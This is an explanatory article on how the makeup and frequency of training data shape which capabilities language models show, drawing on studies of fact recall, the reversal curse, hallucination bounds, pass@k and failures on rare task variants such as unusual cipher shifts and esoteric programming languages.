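# How training data determines which capabilities an AI system can display

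## What is a training distribution, and how could it limit a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots run on such models, and so do agents, which carry out longer jobs by searching the web, running commands or editing files. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model works through examples in batches, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights so that the model would handle those examples a little better. The training distribution is the mix of text, demonstrations and practice tasks used as examples, including how often each kind occurs.

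Models acquire abilities such as translating Welsh or repairing a database through training; engineers don't program them in by hand. A model whose training examples included no Welsh therefore starts at a disadvantage in translating it. Researchers disagree about how much anything else can make up for the missing examples.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in several stages, each on different data. Most don't publish that data, but two recent projects did. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion weights.

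Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training rewards a high probability on the token that actually comes next. The Olmo 3 mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% computer code, and small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedia text. The Olmo 3 team chose these shares. Code made up about 1.5% of the text collected, and the team repeated it until it reached 7% of the mix. The team also repeated the best web pages up to seven times and dropped many of the worst. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant.

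Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a narrower range of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. About a fifth were synthetic mathematics and another fifth were code, while the rest included question-and-answer pairs and written-out reasoning. This added less than 2% to the tokens the 7-billion-weight version had already processed, yet its average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding tests. Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from familiarity with the style of the tests, since one dataset consists of a hundred variations on each of 7,500 practice problems that accompany a well-known benchmark. Mid-training also prepares the model for fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compares token frequencies to measure whether a mid-training mix moves the model's data closer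 to the fine-tuning examples. In ZGCM-1, records of agents at work make up only 1.5% of the mid-training tokens at first and 3.3% by the end.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million examples, many written by other models. The objective is still to predict the next token, but *ZGCM-1* scores the model only on the assistant's reasoning, replies and tool calls. User messages and tool results serve as context, so the model learns what to do after an error message but gets no practice predicting the message. Olmo 3 was then trained on 200,000 pairs of responses, one better and one worse, which raised the probability of the better response relative to the other.

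In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers to imitate. The model attempts each task several times. For Olmo 3, which used about 105,000 tasks, a mathematics answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Code was scored by running tests, and another language model graded open-ended conversation. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score of all attempts at the same task, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so Ettinger and colleagues discard those attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this method therefore has nothing to reinforce on the problems that most need a new way of reasoning.

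### Why frequent patterns receive more learning pressure

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss, an average over all N token positions in the training data:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

The term inside the sum is close to zero when the model gives the right token a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Now sort the positions by the pattern that a model must know in order to predict them: a grammatical rule, say, or the capital of a country. If pattern g accounts for a share f(g) of all positions, and the average loss on those positions is ℓ(g), the same loss becomes

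L = Σ f(g) × ℓ(g)

The loss on each pattern counts toward L in proportion to the pattern's frequency. Suppose a model predicts two patterns equally badly, and one governs 1% of positions while the other governs one position in ten million. Halving the loss on the common pattern lowers L 100,000 times as much as halving the loss on the rare one. The same frequencies scale each pattern's contribution to the gradient, which determines which way training moves each weight.

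Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, examines the gradient on a single token's score. At each position, this gradient is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Training therefore lowers a rare token's score slightly at almost every position and raises it strongly at the few where the token occurs. Under the simplest training procedure, these changes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency, so rarity slows learning but does not bias it.

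However, most developers use procedures such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. That size peaks when the rare token appears, which shrinks the upward push. In a simplified model with a common setting, Kar calculates that a token appearing once in every 20 batches settles at about 77% of its true frequency, and one appearing once in 200 batches at about 3%. The number of tokens affected depends on batch size. In Kar's example, with batches of 4,096 tokens, the 77% figure applies to a token with a frequency of about 12 in a million. With the 12.6 million tokens per step of ZGCM-1's mid-training, it applies at about four in a billion.

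Rare tokens also receive less gradient signal for their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. *TIDE* (2026) calculates that if a token occurs about eight times per billion tokens, its embedding accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal over a training run as that of a very common token. Both calculations concern single tokens. A rare fact usually consists of ordinary words in an unusual arrangement, so these results are only suggestive for facts and procedures.

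Models trained on real text also learn frequent patterns before rare ones. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a given token typically stays flat, drops within a short stretch of training, and then stays flat again. This drop comes early for frequent tokens and much later for rare ones. Models learn books and general web pages early and code last. Difficulty also matters. When the same researchers trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, each equally common, it still mastered the short ones first. A pattern that is both rare and difficult may therefore still be unlearned when training stops.

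### Missing, rare and reliable capabilities

A model that fails a task may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but seldom show it because it assigns correct solutions a low probability. These two cases look the same on a single failed attempt. When most people say that a system "can" do something, they mean that it does so reliably.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) produces all three conditions in one small model by changing only its fine-tuning data. One operation rotates a five-digit string by one place, and another adds three to its first digit. After training on each operation separately, Qwen3-1.7B performed either one almost perfectly, but it solved none of 150 problems that combine the two, even with 64 attempts at each. With 100 examples of combined operations added to its training, 6.4% of its attempts succeeded, and it solved 18% of the problems at least once. With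 300 examples, 75% of attempts succeeded.

The figure for "at least once" has a standard name, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 2% per attempt, pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92.5%. At 0.01% it is about 1.3%.

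| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 27.6% | 92.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.3% | 63.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who makes 128 attempts will almost certainly find the 2% capability on some of the problems tried, but will usually see no difference between a 0.01% capability and none at all. Qu notes that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A capability can therefore be called missing only for a given number of attempts. Another model in that experiment, Gemma-3-1B, also solved none of the 150 problems, but a later check of 2,000 others of the same kind found that it had solved six at least once in 64 attempts.

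The 16-attempt column is also relevant to training, because ZGCM-1's developers tried reinforcement learning with 16 responses to each problem. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 contains at least one success more than a quarter of the time. At 0.01%, only about one group in 600 does, and the others contain nothing to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats this dependence mathematically. It defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for success both in post-training and in the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best. The loss, by contrast, can be a poor predictor of later performance.

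Pass@k needs some care in use. Nobody knows p in advance, and putting an estimated p into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual remedy, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is to generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often k attempts drawn from the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 successes in 200 attempts, this gives a pass@100 of 93.9%, compared with 86.7% from the simple formula. The attempts must also be independent draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as n.

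Averages can also mislead, because a model that always solves two problems in a hundred and never solves the others scores 2% on both pass@1 and pass@128. Guessing can make a model look more capable than it is, since sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore count an answer as correct only when the reasoning steps are also correct. A high pass@128 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 128 answers is right.

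### Two forms of the claim

The strongest claim about training data is that a model can do only what its training data contains examples of. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) comes close to this, concluding from experiments on small models trained from scratch that their step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" once a question departs from the training distribution. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) similarly claims that, in the models it tested, reinforcement learning produced no lines of reasoning that weren't already present in the base model.

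The weak form is that data determine which capabilities are reliable, which are easy to draw out, and which are out of practical reach. For example, Zhang and colleagues pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems, almost all in one kind of setting, such as animals in a zoo. A second setting appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations, and its share of the data varied. All the models then went through the same reinforcement learning, half of it in the second setting. The models failed to carry their skill over to the second setting if it had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% they succeeded even on problems with twenty operations.

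Whether that last success counts against the strong form depends on what "showed" means, because the pretraining data contained no worked twenty-operation problems in the second setting but plenty in the first. If "showed" means the exact text, the strong form is false as soon as a model writes a new sentence. If it covers anything a model could assemble from pieces in the data, hardly any result could refute the strong form. A version between these two is worth testing. It says that a model cannot carry out a procedure that its data never contained as a whole, even if the data contained every step. One well-controlled counterexample would refute that version but not the weak form, which would be in doubt only if large changes to the data did not change a model's strengths and weaknesses.

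Few developers disclose their training data, so nobody outside the company can run either test on most models. Training data therefore often determines what a model can do without users or testers knowing what the data contained. *ZGCM-1* calls the usual filtering recipes, mid-training plans and agent records "proprietary black boxes". This secrecy has also misled researchers, because much published work on reinforcement learning starts from models whose earlier training data are secret. Ettinger and colleagues describe a case where mid-training data had included the test questions, and rewards unrelated to correctness improved scores as much as rewards based on correctness did.

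## How often must a fact appear before a model can use it?

When the training text is public, researchers can count how often a fact occurs in it and compare that count with a model's answers. No fixed number of appearances makes a fact usable. Larger models need fewer appearances, and facts that compete with a lot of other text need more. Even a thousand appearances can be too few if the wording never changes.

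### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large counts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software to identify the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each trivia question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They compared these counts with the answers of BLOOM, a family of models with public training data. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

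The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a typical fact probably appears in the text far less often than the count suggests.

Questions about rare facts do not appear to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, picked 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained the model on the remaining text, about 70% of the original. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents. On questions that had started with few, accuracy was low both before and after the deletion.

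Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy, although their introduction gives 10^15 for the same kind of estimate.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. The quality of recall followed an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the logarithm of the model's parameter count and the logarithm of the amount of training data on the topic. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. Under this formula, a larger model can make up for fewer mentions of a topic. Developers' other choices evidently matter too, because one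 curve fits the four families together less well than it fits models within a family.

### Why the rest of the mix matters

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the mix, and it improved steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million weights, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after processing each one about 3,000 times.

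Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the whole mix. Spending the same capacity on web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the avoidable loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), then the gain from one more unit of capacity falls as M^(−(α+1)). Storing a fact pays only when f exceeds that gain, so the threshold frequency follows

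f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

For their web text, α was about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The exponent in the experiment was 1.152. At that value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

Removing some facts from a model's training data can increase the number it learns. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the 1.28 million biographies and kept the share of biography text the same, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and the 410-million-weight model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was still near zero. Adding one-line versions of real Wikipedia biographies also helped, since a shorter statement can appear more often in the same amount of text.

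These experiments used fairly small models and unusually uniform facts. Facts in real text vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so sharp jumps for single facts could combine into the gradual curves that Kandpal and colleagues found. The numerical precision of training may also shift the threshold. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models pretrained with four-bit numbers learn rare facts more slowly, and that this effect does not show up in the overall loss.

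### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model can also store a fact word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. After hundreds of passes through these texts, a small model could continue them almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about one half of the people and tested it with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its pretraining data. It answered 9.7% correctly, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

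They repeated the experiment with other versions of the biographies:

| Pretraining data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, always the same | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One fixed biography, plus questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

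Using a larger model and repeating the fixed biographies did not make up for their lack of variety. A model more than five times as large still failed after 1,350 passes through them.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the model's internal activity at a chosen point in the text. With fixed biographies, a probe could identify a person's employer only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole sequence of earlier details (this birthday, then that university, then this company) and had not linked it to the person. A question that contains only the person's name leaves out those details. With varied and shuffled biographies, the probe could identify the employer as soon as the person's name had appeared.

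A model can sometimes use a fact that appears in only one wording in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with varied biographies to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people, whose biographies hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities how to store biographies of this kind, and then stored everyone else's the same way. This counts against a very literal reading of the strong claim, because the training data contained neither questions about the original people nor a second wording of their biographies.

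A model can also retain the text of a statement after losing the ability to answer questions about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-weight model on twenty facts, one after another. In 54 cases across facts and repeated runs, the model at the end of training failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. In these cases, it retained a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability.

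Today's largest models also fail to recall some facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them, and with reasoning they still missed 11% or 12%.

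Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success in two tasks but counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions. Comparing rare and popular facts is more informative because the same standards apply to both. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

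The forecast of 10^18 weights therefore looks far too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in their training mixes, though, so a fact that appears only on an obscure web page may still be missing. The wording of the questions made no significant difference in these tests, probably because Wikipedia's facts circulate in many forms, but the direction of the questions did affect the results.

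### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" in *The Reversal Curse*. The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the training text put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one in response to a reversed question. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, but they all kept the same order, and variety helps only with the kinds of change that the training text contains.

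The cause lies largely in the training objective. Reading "A is B" from left to right trains a model to predict B after A, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that it does not directly reinforce predicting A after B. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where the left-to-right model Llama scored 0%.

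Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a well-known celebrity 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent's name from these pairs and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. They could not inspect GPT-4's training data, but text that mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son Tom Cruise is presumably much rarer than text in the opposite order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because so many facts are rare. They propose training on each text twice, once forwards and once with its words in reverse order but names kept intact.

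Later work has narrowed the original claim. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and again found almost no reversal after ordinary fine-tuning. But the same model answered reversed questions almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in the prompt. It also did better than chance after fine-tuning when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which could help it infer that "eagles are a type of bird". Adding model-written reversals and other inferences from the training documents to the fine-tuning data closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

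That remedy adds the missing direction to the data. Changing the training objective may do something similar inside the model. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts through objectives that use context on both sides of a word (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*). They found little evidence that a single representation served both directions. Their measurements better fit a separate entry for each direction.

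The effect is smaller in current models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when Calderon and colleagues asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and reasoning before answering cut this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it. Alternatively, a list of candidate answers may let a model test each one in the direction it learned. For example, a model shown the name Oasis can recall where Oasis first played. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check.

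### Facts that appear once, or never

Some facts appear in the training text only once or not at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of facts that appear only once to derive a lower bound on a base model's errors.

Suppose a training set contains ten statements about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two other people. Then 20% of the statements are about someone who appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next statement, if the text continued, would be about someone new. The model has no information about that person's birthday, and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But pretraining leads the model to state birthdays about as often as the text does, so it will state one anyway and almost always be wrong. Its expected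 error rate on birthdays is therefore about 20%.

Ten statements are too few for any guarantee. The theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training statements whose subject appears only once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million statements and at least 18% with 100 million.

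The minimum error rate comes from facts that never appear in the training data. The number of facts that appear exactly once serves only to estimate how many are missing. In principle, a model could remember every fact it saw once and still make errors at this rate. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found suggest that real base models also forget or never learn many of the facts they see once, and therefore make more errors.

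The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, where nothing else in the data gives a clue to the answer, so it sets no such limit for grammar or arithmetic. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier bound of this kind, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), rules nothing out for a large enough corpus unless one also assumes something about how probable the individual facts are.

The error floor applies to base models. Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which removes the error without supplying the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering and penalising errors to match, so that a mistake loses nine points when the required confidence is 90%.

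### Supplying facts through search and long prompts

A model may not need to remember a fact if it can look it up. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, accuracy was slightly higher on rare facts than on common ones. A simple keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also raised accuracy at every level of frequency, most of all for rare facts. The search was slightly worse at finding rare facts, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

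The case for search is even stronger for small models. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model with only 42 million weights that learned to query databases of known software flaws. Such a model learns to look facts up instead of memorizing them. This tradeoff is worthwhile when facts change faster than developers can retrain the model, a few tools cover most of the questions, and wrong answers have serious consequences.

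Search largely removes the frequency limit for any fact written down where the model can find it. It also gets around the reversal curse, since a model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt. But the model has to decide to search, and if it produces a wrong date with confidence, it may never check, especially if post-training rewarded guessing. It also has to know what to search for. An agent repairing a server may need to recall that an obscure setting exists before it can look up what the setting does. Calderon and colleagues add that remembered knowledge remains important for speed, fluency and connecting facts across contexts.

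Long prompts also have limits. When Lampinen and colleagues put their largest datasets in the prompt, they used only an eighth of the documents, partly because longer prompts caused interference. Even then, the model gained little on questions about categories for which the documents gave only one fact, the broader category they belonged to, and it had to work out the rest. A retrieved manual has a similar limitation. It can list the steps of a procedure, but the model still needs the skill to carry them out, and that skill may be reliable only for the forms of the task that were common in training.

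## Why does a model succeed at the common form of a task and fail at a rare one?

Several studies found language models that performed a procedure well in the form most common in their training text but badly in another form with the same steps. By contrast, a person who can work out the date three days from now can also work out the date four days from now. The best current models make far fewer of these mistakes, partly because they reason before answering and use tools. Models that score alike on ordinary tests can still differ greatly on unfamiliar forms.

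### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!", and a shift of 12 turns it into "Efmk tqdq!". A person decodes both messages the same way, by moving each letter back by the shift. But people in online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so it is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12.

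McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested models on all 25 shift ciphers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used the shifts most common on the web, which are 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% of those that used any other. Claude 3 managed some of the rare shifts but still did noticeably better at 13. The pattern also appeared outside ciphers. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common variant of Pig Latin and 23% into a rare one.

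Accuracy depended on how likely the hidden text was, as well as on the shift. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues also replaced one word in likely sentences with a grammatical but improbable one. When decoding these sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a message about names that "were chanted for security reasons".

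Bayes' rule explains both effects. The probability of an answer, given a coded message, is

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Here P(message | answer) measures how well an answer fits the code, and P(answer) is how likely it would be as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of zero, so ordinary likelihood makes no difference. A model's estimates are never that exact. Suppose a model gives "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed", which differs by one letter, a fit of 0.05. If "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, and the model puts about 85% of its probability on the wrong word. If practice had lowered the fit of "changed" to 0.001, the model would put about 90% on the right word. A model has had less practice with a rare shift, so its estimates of fit are worse and ordinary likelihood has more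 influence on its answer.

The familiarity of the input mattered much less, with little or no effect in most of the tasks. The one large exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, which a model can't work out from the name. This exception fits the evidence on rare facts in the previous section. A model that has learned a procedure can usually apply it to new inputs, but it has more trouble with a new version of the procedure.

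McCoy and colleagues compared performance between conditions and did not claim that the models were incapable of the rare versions. They mostly asked for an answer without encouraging the model to reason first. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained specifically to reason. o1 substantially outperformed earlier models on many of the tasks, but it still did better when the answer was likely or the task was common.

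Clearer instructions also help with rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that generates instructions for a whole type of task. These instructions improved decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because they spell out what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. At a shift of 10, though, Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse. Where the instructions did help, the model must already have had most of the skill it needed.

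### Arithmetic in an unusual base

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) altered the assumptions behind familiar tasks. For example, language models had been able to add two-digit numbers in base ten for years, and the paper tested them in base 8, 9, 11 and 16 instead.

In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 25 and 48, we first add 5 and 8. The total is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 74. A model that falls back on its usual base-ten arithmetic will answer 73, which looks reasonable but is wrong.

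Wu and colleagues checked separately that each model understood the bases by testing whether it knew which number comes next. In base nine, for example, 10 follows 8. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarizes the findings across the altered tasks as a consistent and substantial drop in accuracy, even though the models understood the instructions. Passing the check makes it less likely that a model simply misunderstood the question, but it does not prove that the model had every skill it needed, because counting in base nine is much easier than adding in it.

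### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

Researchers can only estimate how often each form of a task occurred in a commercial model's training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on a single game, the 15 puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

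Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of text. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the end. A separate algorithm solved a million random boards to produce the training data, and the model learned to predict the next token. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm would have.

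The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion possible boards, so a million examples cover roughly one in ten million. The model could not have reached that score by memorizing boards, so it must have learned a procedure that worked on boards that were not in its training data.

But when Bhatia started the model one move from the solution, it made several unnecessary moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

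Boards within 20 moves of the solution are easy but very rare. They make up only about one random board in three million, so a training set of a million boards probably contained none as a starting position. The model had been trained on the last move a million times, because every training solution included it, but always after a long series of earlier moves. The training data almost certainly never included a board one move from the solution as a starting position, written out in the first 16 tokens.

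Large commercial models have made a similar mistake with famous puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) collected 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers and edited each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. The leading models of the time did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions. Some of these errors may have occurred because a model took the small change for a typing error and answered the famous question instead. Even then, the model was relying on the familiar version. This explanation doesn't apply to Bhatia's model, which had no user whose intentions it might misread.

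### Programming in esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested whether programming skill carries over to languages that few people use. They wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as curiosities or challenges:

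- Brainfuck has eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can travel across them in four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, with calculations written as dialogue.

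The benchmark came out in March 2026 and covered five models: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Sharma and Chopra gave each model documentation for the language and compared five prompting strategies. One added nothing else, another added three solved examples, and the other three allowed up to five rounds of revision. Of those three, one showed the model the test results directly, another added comments from a separate critic, and the last divided the work between a planner, a coder and a critic. A program had to pass all six tests to count as a solution.

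GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score by any model with any strategy was nine of the 80 problems (11.2%), which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it received test results. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in these languages. Giving models solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, and allowing eight attempts at each problem helped little more.

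Examples in the prompt can help a model more when a new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, and Sharma and Chopra note that examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth derives from Python, while Brainfuck and Befunge-98 have no such relative among the common languages.

The March results soon became a poor guide to what models could do with tools. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page reported that agents with interpreters, which run a program and show its output, scored about twice as high as models that only received prompts. OpenAI's Codex agent had the best result, 13.8% on Brainfuck. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages.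 Each agent could run any number of programs, save files for later problems, and submit up to three solutions to hidden tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, best prompting strategy | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
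| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

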